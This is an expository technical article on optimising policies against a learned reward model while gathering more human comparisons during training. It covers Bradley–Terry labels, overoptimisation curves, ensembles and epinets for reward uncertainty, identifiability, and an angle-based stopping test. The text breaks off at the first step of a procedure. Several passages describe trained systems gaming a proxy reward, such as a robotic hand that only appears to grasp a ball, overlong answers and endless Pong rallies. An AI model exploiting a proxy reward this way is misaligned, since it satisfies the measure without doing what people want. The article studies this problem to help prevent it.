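# Policy optimisation that gathers information about the reward during training

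## The problem of optimising a reward that is only partly known

Reinforcement learning improves a system's behaviour by trial and error, using a numerical score called the reward. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. Nobody can write such rules for most of what people want from an AI system, so developers optimise against an estimate of the reward, usually one fitted to human judgements. They can fit the estimate once, before training starts, or let the optimiser keep collecting evidence about the reward during training, so that the estimate improves where training turns out to need it. The hard part of the second approach is knowing when another judgement is worth collecting.

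### An assistant trained on comparisons

An assistant that answers written questions has a policy, written π, that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a given question. Policy optimisation is any procedure that shifts those probabilities towards answers with a higher reward. The true reward is the function that captures what the people concerned want from an answer. Nobody observes it directly, so training uses an estimate of it, called a proxy reward. The proxy comes from a reward model, a learned function, usually a neural network, that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number.

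Developers fit a reward model to labels collected through queries. In the simplest query, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and that choice is the label. Developers can collect labels offline (all before optimisation), periodically (in a few rounds) or online (continuously as the policy changes).

When the assistant gives one answer and stops, the quantity to maximise is the average reward of its answers. An assistant that books a journey over forty steps needs a sum over steps, the return, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the rewards that come later. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected return of a policy under a reward function R as

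J_R(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ],

where s_t is the state at step t and a_t the action taken there. Regret is the true reward that a policy forgoes: J_R(π*) − J_R(π), with R the true reward and π* the best policy under it. One can compute regret for the finished policy alone, or sum it over all the policies that ran during training, in which case bad behaviour along the way counts too.

### What a label reveals

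The standard link between labels and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

When two answers have equal reward, people choose each one half the time. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, people choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, they choose it 95 per cent of the time. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities. Fitting a reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the labels people gave as probable as possible.

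Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the formula to short video clips of behaviour by summing the reward over each clip. They compared it to the Elo system in chess, where a difference in points estimates the chance that one player beats the other. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistaken label falls to zero as the gap in reward grows, but people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, so the chance of a wrong label never falls below 5 per cent.

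Reward uncertainty is doubt about the reward function itself, and more labels can remove it. Label noise is randomness in people's choices that would remain even if the true reward were known. For example, if two answers are almost equally good, labels on that pair will split about evenly however many people judge it. An algorithm that chooses which pairs to ask about has to distinguish reward uncertainty from label noise, because more labels on an evenly split pair may add no information about the reward.

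Noisy labels are less informative but still useful. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of people and drew its labels from the Bradley–Terry formula. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6 per cent differed from those a noiseless judge would have given. Reward models trained on them still improved with more data along the same curve as before, although the fit was slightly looser.

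Collecting more labels does not correct a wrong assumption about how labels arise. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* notes that no type of data shows a reward function directly, so every method has to assume some relation between the data and the reward. Training on comparisons assumes that labels follow the true reward apart from noise of the kind just described. If people reliably prefer behaviour that only looks right, the reward model will converge on rewarding that appearance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to appear to grasp a ball, a fault that more comparisons of the same kind would not have corrected.

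### Why a dataset fixed in advance falls short

Even if its labels are honest, a dataset gathered before training becomes less useful as optimisation changes the policy. The labels cover answers from the early policy, but optimisation favours answers that the reward model scores highly, and these grow less and less like the answers that people checked. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better among the labelled ones, the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers without limit, and the policy drifts towards lengths at which extra length no longer helps. They report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

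To measure the effect, their main experiment used labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold model, because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised language models against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation.

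To describe the curves they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The gold score then followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α sets the gain per unit of distance at the start and β sets how fast further distance eats into it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at d = α/2β, and past that point every further improvement in the proxy costs true reward.

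The gold score eventually fell instead of levelling off, which would not happen if the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. In that case, choosing answers with a high proxy score would still raise the true reward, though by less than the proxy score suggested. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. They argue for this explanation but did not isolate the cause in an experiment, and noise with a different distribution could also make the score fall. If Gao and colleagues are right, the remedy is to gather new evidence about those answers.

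More evidence of the old kind helps too, up to a point. In the same experiments four passes over one set of labels changed the gold score not at all, whereas a single pass over four times as many labels did substantially better. The returns shrink quickly, however. Aouad and colleagues prove, for a simplified model in which the rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, that the gain over the initial policy cannot exceed

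σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Here M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that the policy is allowed, σ the spread of true rewards and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The three researchers then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best score reached, against 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M (a curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent). Over that 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) grows by a factor of only 1.4. The proof assumes that the pairs were chosen without any information about the rewards, and the researchers leave adaptive collection to future work. Their curve is thus a baseline that an optimiser that can request comparisons should try to beat, and nobody has shown by how much it can.

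A short calculation by Gao and colleagues suggests what fresh labels might buy. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the final score. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, and it is expected to fail once the rounds become too short. Retraining also does not change the α term, so any loss from selecting on plain noise remains.

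### Early labels against continuing ones

The classic demonstration that people should keep providing labels during training predates these curves. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them access to the true reward. Three processes ran side by side: the policy acted and improved against the current reward model, the system picked pairs of clips from that behaviour for a person to compare, and the reward model learned from the comparisons so far. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the average judgement took three to five seconds. People could also declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or say that they could not tell, which removed the pair from the data. With 700 labels, the robots came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. With 5,500 human labels, the Atari agents matched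 it on some of the seven games and did less well on others.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. The variant whose reward model learned only from labels gathered at the beginning of training performed poorly. Their explanation is that the situations the policy visits change as it learns, so an early reward model captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can produce bizarre behaviour. In the table tennis game Pong, such a policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played very long rallies that repeated the same sequence indefinitely. A plausible explanation is that an untrained player constantly misses the ball and almost never wins a point, so the early clips contained plenty of evidence about losing points and little about scoring them.

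The comparison is small, with each curve averaging three to five runs, and the labels in these variants came from a program that followed the game's own score, so they contained no human error. Still, the failure in Pong is the kind that the argument about unchecked behaviour predicts, and the authors concluded that, in general, feedback has to be interwoven with learning rather than supplied once.

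The same series of tests showed that choosing queries selectively to save labels can hurt performance. The full method used an ensemble of three reward models, each fitted to a different random resample of the labels. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the three models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked less well than picking pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and said a better criterion would be the expected value of the information in an answer, which they did not try. Disagreement within an ensemble indicates uncertainty about a pair, but not whether resolving that uncertainty would change what the policy does.

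### A loop of five steps

An optimiser that gathers evidence as it trains can be laid out as a cycle:

1. Hold a belief about the reward. In the ideal case this is a posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions after taking the labels so far into account; in practice it is often something rougher, such as an ensemble.
2. Improve the policy against that belief.
3. Test whether the remaining doubt matters, that is, whether reward functions that still fit the labels disagree about where the policy should go next.
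4. If they do, choose a query.
5. Update the belief with the label and go back to improving the policy.

The 2017 system had every part of this cycle except the test, and instead followed a fixed schedule for collecting comparisons. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from a randomly initialised policy at the start. After T frames of training, the labelling rate was proportional to 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000), so it had halved by the two-millionth frame. This was meant to produce a decent reward model early while still allowing it to adapt as the policy reached new situations. But under such a schedule, people label comparisons least often late in training, when the policy may have moved furthest from the behaviour they first judged. The rate also doesn't depend on whether uncertainty about the reward is harmful in a given task.

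Doubt about the reward often seems to be harmless. Karwowski and colleagues optimised proxy rewards in 30,400 small simulated problems, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them. In the rest, extra labels had no such fall to prevent, although the final policy may well have been worse than the best one. They proposed starting with an initial estimate of the true reward and refining it as its ambiguity becomes relevant to the optimisation. They suggested that their theorem about when to stop optimising a proxy could be used to check when more information is needed, but they left most of the work on such an algorithm for later.

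### Unknown environments and unknown rewards

Reinforcement learning already has a large literature on exploration, most of which concerns a different kind of ignorance. The occupancy measure of a policy, written η, makes the difference exact. It lists, for each state and action, how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps discounted by γ. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward:

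J_R(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a).

A learner needs to know its environment to predict which η a policy will produce. Even if it predicts η perfectly, it cannot tell how good η is without knowing the reward. The question-answering assistant has little uncertainty about its environment, since an answer is simply the text it writes, so nearly all of its uncertainty is about R. A walking robot is uncertain about both, and by practising it can learn what happens when it leans forward but not whether people like the result.

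The two problems can also make each other harder. In Enduro, an Atari driving game, a player that acts at random seldom overtakes another car, so few clips show successful overtaking, and labels based on the game's score provide little information about it. Christiano and colleagues found that labels from human judges worked better than labels based on the score, because the judges tended to reward any progress towards passing a car.

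How the learner gets evidence about the reward also matters. In the textbook setting, the environment returns a reward after each action, so the learner can only find out how bad an action is by taking it, which adds to its regret. A person, however, can compare two draft answers that no user will ever receive. This takes the person's time, which in 2017 already cost a similar amount to the computing: Christiano and colleagues put a day's training on an Atari game at about $25 and 5,000 labels at about $36, based on the US minimum wage. Regret and the number of queries are therefore separate measures, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. They are easiest to separate for text. In robotics, a robot has to perform a behaviour before anyone can judge a clip of it, and whether a bad outcome such as a fall counts as regret depends on whether it happened in a simulator.

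## How the algorithm represents what it does not know about the reward

An ordinary reward model returns a single number for an answer, regardless of how many labels, if any, support it. An optimiser that decides when to collect more evidence also needs an estimate of its uncertainty about the reward. It can keep a set of reward functions that still fit the labels, a posterior distribution over reward functions, or an ensemble whose disagreement approximates the uncertainty in a posterior. The more exact methods require too much computation for large networks, and the methods that are feasible can miss large errors.

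### One label and two hypotheses

Suppose the assistant has written answers A and B to one question and only two reward functions are possible. Either A is better by 1 or B is better by 1, and before any labels arrive each possibility has probability 0.5. A person then picks A. The Bradley–Terry formula gives that choice a probability of 0.731 if A is better and 0.269 if B is better, so by Bayes' rule

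P(A is better, given the label) = (0.5 × 0.731) / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.269) = 0.731.

The label has multiplied the odds on A by 0.731/0.269, which is e, or about 2.72. Another label for A multiplies them by e again and brings the probability of A to 0.88. A label for B cancels one for A. Once A is five labels ahead, its probability is 0.993.

Suppose instead that A and B are known to be equally good. The prediction for the next label is again 50 per cent, but no label will change it. Telling reward uncertainty apart from label noise therefore requires predicting two labels together. If the answers are equally good, two people both pick A with probability 0.25. Under the two hypotheses, that probability is 0.5 × 0.731² + 0.5 × 0.269², or about 0.30, because the first label is evidence about the second.

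*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) tests whether a model represents its own ignorance by how well it predicts several labels jointly. In the paper's example, a network gives equal probability to a drawing being labelled a rabbit or a duck, either because people are split or because the network has seen too little data. The paper proves that in some decision problems a model can predict single labels well and still lead to choices no better than random guessing, while good joint predictions always lead to nearly optimal choices.

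### Sets of rewards and Gaussian posteriors

The simplest record is the set of all reward functions consistent with the labels. If people never make mistakes, a label preferring A to B removes every function that scores B higher. When the reward is a weighted sum of d features, each function is a point in d-dimensional space, and each label cuts the space with a plane and removes one side. The algorithm only has to store the cuts. However, a single mistaken label can permanently remove the true reward. The usual fix is to keep every function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, so that a new label moves the boundary of the set only slightly. A worst-case guarantee needs something like this set, but nobody can list it for a large neural network.

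A Bayesian linear model stores a probability distribution over the weights instead. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, describe a version for language models, in which a frozen language model turns a question and answer into a vector z and the reward is the product θᵀz. The weights θ start with a normal distribution of mean zero and variance 1/λ in every direction. Bradley–Terry labels do not keep the distribution exactly normal, so the method fits a normal distribution around the most probable θ. The inverse of its covariance matrix is

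H = λI + Σ w (z_A − z_B)(z_A − z_B)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs, and the uncertainty about one answer's reward is u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Each label adds one term to H, which reduces the uncertainty along the direction in which the two answers differ. The weight w is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the predicted gap. It peaks at 1/4 when both answers are predicted to be equally likely to win, and falls towards zero as the predicted probability of either one winning approaches 1. With a single feature, λ = 1 and two answers that differ by 2, a label on an evenly matched pair raises H from 1 to 2 and cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.71.

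Storing H takes d² numbers, and each prediction needs one multiplication by a d × d matrix. The weights w would have to be recomputed for all old labels whenever θ changes, so Yang and colleagues follow earlier work and leave them out. Leaving them out gives every comparison at least four times the weight it has in the formula.

A Gaussian process stores the labelled answers and replaces the fixed list of features with a kernel, a function that gives the assumed correlation between the rewards of any two answers. A label on A and B therefore also changes the estimated rewards of similar answers and reduces the uncertainty about them. If the kernel decreases with distance, the uncertainty returns to its original level far from the labelled answers. An optimiser needs this when its policy starts producing answers unlike the labelled ones. The computation needed for exact results grows with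 the cube of the number of labelled answers, and the estimates are reliable only if the kernel measures similarity well. The Bayesian linear model is the special case in which the correlation comes from the product of the two answers' vectors z.

### Ensembles

An ensemble of K reward models uses their average score as the reward estimate and the standard deviation of their scores as the uncertainty. To make the models differ, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave each one a new random final layer. Separately for each model, they also counted each comparison either double or not at all, with equal probability.

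Each ensemble member that receives a label takes a training step that makes the label more probable under that member, and the members' predictions for similar pairs usually become more similar. Training and running K full models takes K times as much compute as training and running one. Some versions use less compute by sharing a single language model and training only K small output networks, called heads, on top of it.

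When rewards are learned from comparisons, the standard deviation across ensemble members can be misleading. Only differences in reward affect the labels, so each member can add its own constant to the rewards of all answers to a question. If one member scores A and B at 5 and 4 and another scores them at 1 and 0, they agree exactly about the comparison but seem to disagree widely about A. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this by adding a small penalty on (r(A) + r(B))² during training, which pulls the rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. Measuring the spread of r(A) − r(B) avoids the problem without a penalty.

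Small ensembles also give poor estimates of spread. If the scores are normally distributed, the relative error in the estimated variance is √(2/(K − 1)) for an ensemble of K members. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) puts this error at about 71 per cent for five members. By the same formula, 100 members would reduce it to 14 per cent, but few developers can afford 100 large reward models.

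### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network gets the effect of many members from one network. It takes an extra input, the epistemic index, and its output for a given answer varies with the index wherever the data leave the output open. An ordinary ensemble fits this description, with the index as the number of the member. The saving comes from a component that Osband and colleagues call an epinet, a small network that takes the internal features of a large one and adds an index-dependent correction to its output:

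correction = learnable part + fixed random part.

The fixed part, or prior network, keeps its random weights throughout. At the start it supplies the variation between indices. Training then adjusts the learnable part until the total fits the labels at every index, which cancels the random variation near labelled answers but leaves it elsewhere. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025), which applies such networks to chemistry, explains the design by noting that the training loss only reduces uncertainty near the training data, so the variation elsewhere has to come from the architecture.

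On ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, an ordinary network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's networks. The test involved neither rewards nor a policy searching for high scores. For reward models, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, put 100 trained heads and 100 fixed prior networks on one shared body. This adds well under 5 per cent to nine billion parameters. Each batch of labels updates the main estimate first, then each head with the body frozen.

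### What a mean and a variance leave out

Many methods reduce all these candidate rewards to an average and a variance before the optimiser uses them. Hahami and colleagues show what that assumes. They start from a full distribution over the reward r of an answer and derive a single cautious score,

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β is the weight that training places on keeping the policy close to its starting point. Three common ways of combining an ensemble turn out to be versions of this formula. A very large β gives the plain average, and a β near zero gives the lowest member's score. If the distribution is normal, the formula reduces exactly to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

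The normal shortcut fails when the members split into two groups. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten members, eight of whom score a suspect answer highly while two flag it as bad. Suppose the scores are +1 and −1 and β is 0.2. The full formula then gives about −0.68, while the shortcut gives −1.18, which is lower than any member's score. Members are likely to split this way when the labels fit two explanations, as in the example of A and B.

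The account is purely theoretical. It suggests that variance penalties work in practice because real ensembles are roughly symmetric with a single peak, but it doesn't examine any ensembles. The formula also needs a distribution whose width matches the actual errors, and none of the methods above guarantees one.

### Calibration and shared errors

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. For example, among pairs where it gives option A a 70 per cent chance of being chosen, people should pick A 70 per cent of the time. Calibration is a poor measure of reward uncertainty, because a model can correctly predict an even split without indicating whether more labels would change the prediction.

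Gleave and Irving trained ensembles on people's comparisons of summaries, and the predicted probabilities were well calibrated. They then let a 417-million-parameter ensemble choose 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000, but choosing by disagreement did no better than choosing at random. To find out why, they replaced people with a model whose choice probabilities they knew, and compared the ensemble's disagreement on each pair with its error. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.36, and larger ensembles and larger models improved it only modestly. They suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained language model.

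To test that suspicion, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each of them five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, but the models diverged away from the labelled data. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for dialogue. Models that shared pretraining scored each other's picks too highly. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning will therefore tend to show little uncertainty about answers that models with different pretraining would score lower.

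Ensemble members shared some errors even when they were pretrained separately. In one case, all of them gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question. Policies trained against the ensembles still came to produce overlong summaries and dialogue answers in a stock format. Every member was trained on the same labels, and varying the seed cannot reveal an error that the labels encourage. For example, five models may all learn the preference for length that Gao and colleagues described, and give absurdly long answers similarly high scores.

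*RewardUQ* has the broadest comparison of methods so far. Yang and colleagues tested four:

- 20 heads on a frozen language model;
- eight low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that alter the whole network;
- 20 random dropout masks, each of which switches off some of the network's units, applied to a policy whose answer probabilities imply a reward;
- the Bayesian linear model.

They trained these on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, using language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (only up to 4 billion for the adapters and dropout). They then evaluated them on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Each method gives an interval around every reward, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. The ranking score increases with confidence in correct predictions and decreases with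 confidence in wrong ones, with some weight on overall accuracy.

The Bayesian linear model performed best in most settings but did worse than the heads on the smallest dataset. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs, than when it was a general-purpose model. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence in the larger models.

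For the two models the researchers examined in detail, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. The error in the bounds was below 0.01, but this measure counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds would score perfectly. The researchers also deliberately left reinforcement learning out of the study, so their results concern a fixed test set, whereas the worst errors in the earlier work appeared on answers that optimisation had selected.

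### What a given kind of label cannot settle

Some ambiguity about the reward remains however many labels the algorithm collects. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a data source as a function f that maps each reward function to the data it would produce with unlimited sampling. If f(R₁) = f(R₂) for two different reward functions, that source cannot distinguish them, and the reward is only partially identifiable. The paper treats the use of the reward, such as finding the best policy, as another function g. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

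For an assistant that gives one answer and stops, the constant that can be added to all answers to a question is harmless, because it never changes which answer is best. Tasks with many steps have a counterpart called potential shaping. Take any function Φ of the state and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Over a complete run, each step's γΦ(s′) cancels against the next step's −Φ(s), and only −Φ of the starting state remains. If Φ has the same value in every starting state, all returns shift by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete runs leave only this ambiguity, apart from rewards for transitions that no run can reach. Neither affects which policy is best. If people also compare arbitrary fragments of runs, including single steps, only the rewards of impossible transitions stay open.

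Perfectly reliable labels can reveal less about the reward than noisy ones. Consider a task that ends after one step, with outcomes worth 0, 1 and x, where x is greater than 1. A person who never errs ranks them in the same order whether x is 1.5 or 10. But an even gamble between 0 and x is worse than a certain 1 if x is 1.5, and much better if x is 10, so the ambiguity affects which policy is best. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the rate of mistakes reveals the size of the gap in value between two outcomes. Asking the person to choose between gambles would also reveal it. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between gambles determine the reward except for shaping, its overall scale and its values on unreachable transitions.

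Ambiguity about the reward that is harmless in one environment can be harmful in another. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 100 and −98, so an expert would behave the same way under both, and demonstrations cannot distinguish them. If the action later always leads to Y, its reward is 1 in the first case and −98 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the reward can depend on the outcome of an action, demonstrations do not constrain the new average reward of any action whose consequences change. People who compare clips see the outcomes, so they can tell X from Y.

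An optimiser that queries wherever its posterior is wide would waste labels on uncertainty that no label can reduce. In the Bayesian linear model, a feature shared by all answers to a question cancels in z_A − z_B, so H never grows in that direction and the uncertainty u about a single answer can stay high forever. The gap between two answers determines which one the policy should favour, and the uncertainty about that gap, √((z_A − z_B)ᵀH⁻¹(z_A − z_B)), does shrink.

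### When the assumed link to the labels is wrong

All these results assume that people produce labels the way the algorithm models them. Skalse and colleagues stress that their findings on comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, and they expect real human data to violate such assumptions. A model with the wrong link between reward and labels is misspecified and can become more confident in a wrong answer.

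In the earlier example with two hypotheses about A and B, suppose that A is better by 1 but B looks more polished, so people pick B 60 per cent of the time. After 50 labels, B is typically ten ahead. Each label in that lead multiplies the odds by e, so the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis. This happens even though the true hypothesis was among the candidates and every update followed Bayes' rule. An ensemble would make the same error, because all its members learn from the same labels and would come to rate B higher. An optimiser that requests labels only when its candidates disagree would then stop requesting them.

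A noise model that allows for random answers limits the damage a single wrong label can do. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so one label can multiply the odds by at most 19, however large the supposed gap in reward. This assumption offers little protection against a steady bias, because the biased labels still accumulate in the same direction.

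Pooling labels from people who want different things misleads in another way. If 60 per cent of people firmly prefer formal answers and 40 per cent firmly prefer informal ones, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of formality, as it would if everyone had the same mild preference. More labels make the estimate more precise but don't reveal that there are two groups.

The labels can reveal some wrong assumptions. If people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that they will choose A over C 88 per cent of the time, and a clearly different rate shows that the formula does not fit. This test can miss a consistent preference for polish, because people then choose as if polish were part of the reward. Detecting that preference requires other evidence, such as a slower check of whether the polished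 answer is correct.

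## A worst-case test for when more reward data is needed

An optimiser has to compare its uncertainty about the reward with its next policy update to tell whether a label would change the policy's behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues used the geometry of reinforcement learning to derive a way to make this comparison. They applied it mainly to stop training before Goodhart's law takes effect. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people optimise for it.

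### Policies as points in a polytope

The test represents each policy as a point, its occupancy measure η. The return is linear in η, so a step of a given length and direction changes the return by the same amount wherever it starts.

Only some lists of frequencies are possible. No frequency can be negative, and visits to each state have to balance:

Σ_a η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} τ(s, a, s′) η(s, a).

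Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in state s′, and τ(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The values of η that meet these conditions form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, such as a polygon. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. With |S| states and |A| actions, it has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. For a single decision among three actions, η is the three probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle with one corner per action. If the reward is known, finding the best policy means going as far as possible within the polytope in the direction set by the reward, and at least one corner is always optimal.

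Added constants and potential shaping do not affect how policies compare. Karwowski and colleagues remove them with a projection M, which keeps only the component of the reward along directions in which policies can differ. The projected angle between two rewards R₀ and R₁ is the angle between MR₀ and MR₁. It is 0° exactly when they rank all policies in the same order, and 180° when they rank them in opposite orders.

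### Where the path bends

Let R₁ be the proxy and R₀ the true reward. Steepest ascent moves η in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, that direction is parallel to MR₁, and the true reward also rises as long as the projected angle is below 90°. Eventually the frequency of some action reaches zero and the path hits a face. It then continues along the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. This new direction is less aligned with MR₁ and may be more than 90° from MR₀. If it is, the true reward then falls while the proxy keeps rising.

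The path can bend many times, and each bend brings a new risk. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next. The path therefore becomes less and less aligned with the proxy, and later segments are more likely to do harm. The researchers expect, but do not prove, that most policy optimisation roughly follows this path.

This explanation of overoptimisation differs from the one Gao and colleagues favoured, in which the reward model makes its worst errors on answers unlike its training data. In the geometric account, the proxy can have the same modest error throughout. The true reward rises and then falls because the constraints on the policy change which part of the proxy the policy follows.

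### The angle test

Suppose the developers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Theorem 1 compares any two policies A and B. Some reward within that angle prefers A to B if and only if

[J_{R₁}(B) − J_{R₁}(A)] / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin(θ) · ‖MR₁‖.

The left side is the proxy gain from A to B per unit change in occupancy. On the right, ‖MR₁‖ is the length of the projected proxy and the largest gain per unit that any step could achieve. Dividing the left side by ‖MR₁‖ gives a slope ratio, which is 1 for a step parallel to the proxy and 0 for a step that leaves the proxy unchanged.

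The proof uses the angle φ between the step and the proxy. The slope ratio is cos φ. A step lowers a reward if the angle between them exceeds 90°. Among the permitted rewards, which lie within θ of the proxy, the one furthest from the step is at an angle of φ + θ to the step. So the step lowers some permitted reward if and only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently cos φ < sin θ. The theorem is stated for θ up to 180°, but this proof works only for θ up to 90°.

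Corollary 1 turns the comparison into a stopping rule, under which optimisation stops at the first policy from which the next step has a slope ratio below sin θ. Every earlier step passed the test, so none of them can have lowered the true reward. A bound of 5° allows steps with a slope ratio down to 0.09, while a bound of 30° requires a ratio of at least 0.5. The paper's pseudocode wrongly reverses the corollary's inequality, so it continues while the gain is small.

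### Three actions and one question

Suppose a policy makes one decision among three actions with proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and starts by choosing each action a third of the time. Subtracting the average reward of 0.6 from each gives the projected proxy, (0.4, 0.2, −0.6), whose length is 0.75.

Ascent moves in that direction, making the first two actions more likely and the third less likely. This step has a slope ratio of 1, so it passes for any θ below 90°. The step ends when the third action reaches probability zero, at about (0.56, 0.44, 0). From there, only shifting probability from action 2 to action 1 can raise the proxy. The gain per unit of distance is (1 − 0.8)/√2, or 0.14, and dividing by 0.75 gives a slope ratio of about 0.19. This is the sine of 10.9°, so the rule stops the ascent if the bound θ is larger than that.

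When the optimisation halts, the angles between rewards also show which comparison is in doubt. The reward (0.9, 0.9, 0), which makes the first two actions equally good, lies 10.9° from the proxy, and rewards beyond it on that side rank action 2 first. A reward that made actions 2 and 3 equally good would have to lie at least 49.1° away, and one that did so for actions 1 and 3 at least 70.9° away. With a bound of 25°, every permitted reward therefore ranks action 3 last, so it would help the next step to ask whether action 1 is better than action 2, but not to ask about action 3.

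Suppose a person who makes no mistakes answers that action 1 is better. The permitted directions extended 25° to either side of the proxy, and the answer reduces one side to 10.9°. Taking the middle of the remaining range as the new proxy gives rewards of about (1, 0.68, 0) and a new bound of 17.9°. The slope ratio of the next step has risen to 0.31, which equals the sine of the new bound, so the step passes and training continues to the corner where the policy always takes action 1. If the person prefers action 2 instead, the new proxy is about (0.87, 1, 0) with a bound of 7.1°, and training reverses towards the corner where the policy always takes action 2.

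The true return of the final policy then depends on the rule as follows:

| Rule | True reward (1, 0.8, 0) | True reward (0.8, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the first proxy to the end | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Stop at the edge | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Ask, then continue | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Real labels are noisier. If these rewards are on the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 means that people pick the better action only 55 per cent of the time. Deciding with 95 per cent confidence whether the gap is +0.2 or −0.2 then requires one action to lead by 15 labels, which takes about 136 labels in total on average. The test tends to halt training at near-ties in the proxy, where labels are least reliable.

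The test also ignores the size of the possible loss and gain. With a bound of 11°, only slightly above the threshold, it still stops at the edge, even though the rest of the path would lose about 0.0009 under the worst permitted reward and the proxy predicts a gain of 0.089. Weighing these amounts requires a measure of the value of an answer.

### Asking instead of stopping

Karwowski and colleagues sketch a version of this loop in an appendix. It relies on an oracle, an idealised source of information about the true reward. Given a proxy and a valid bound on its angle to the true reward, the oracle returns a better proxy and a new valid bound, and the bounds shrink towards zero over repeated calls. The procedure, corrected to match the theorem, runs like this:

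1. Start with a random proxy, a uniformly random policy and a bound of 90°.
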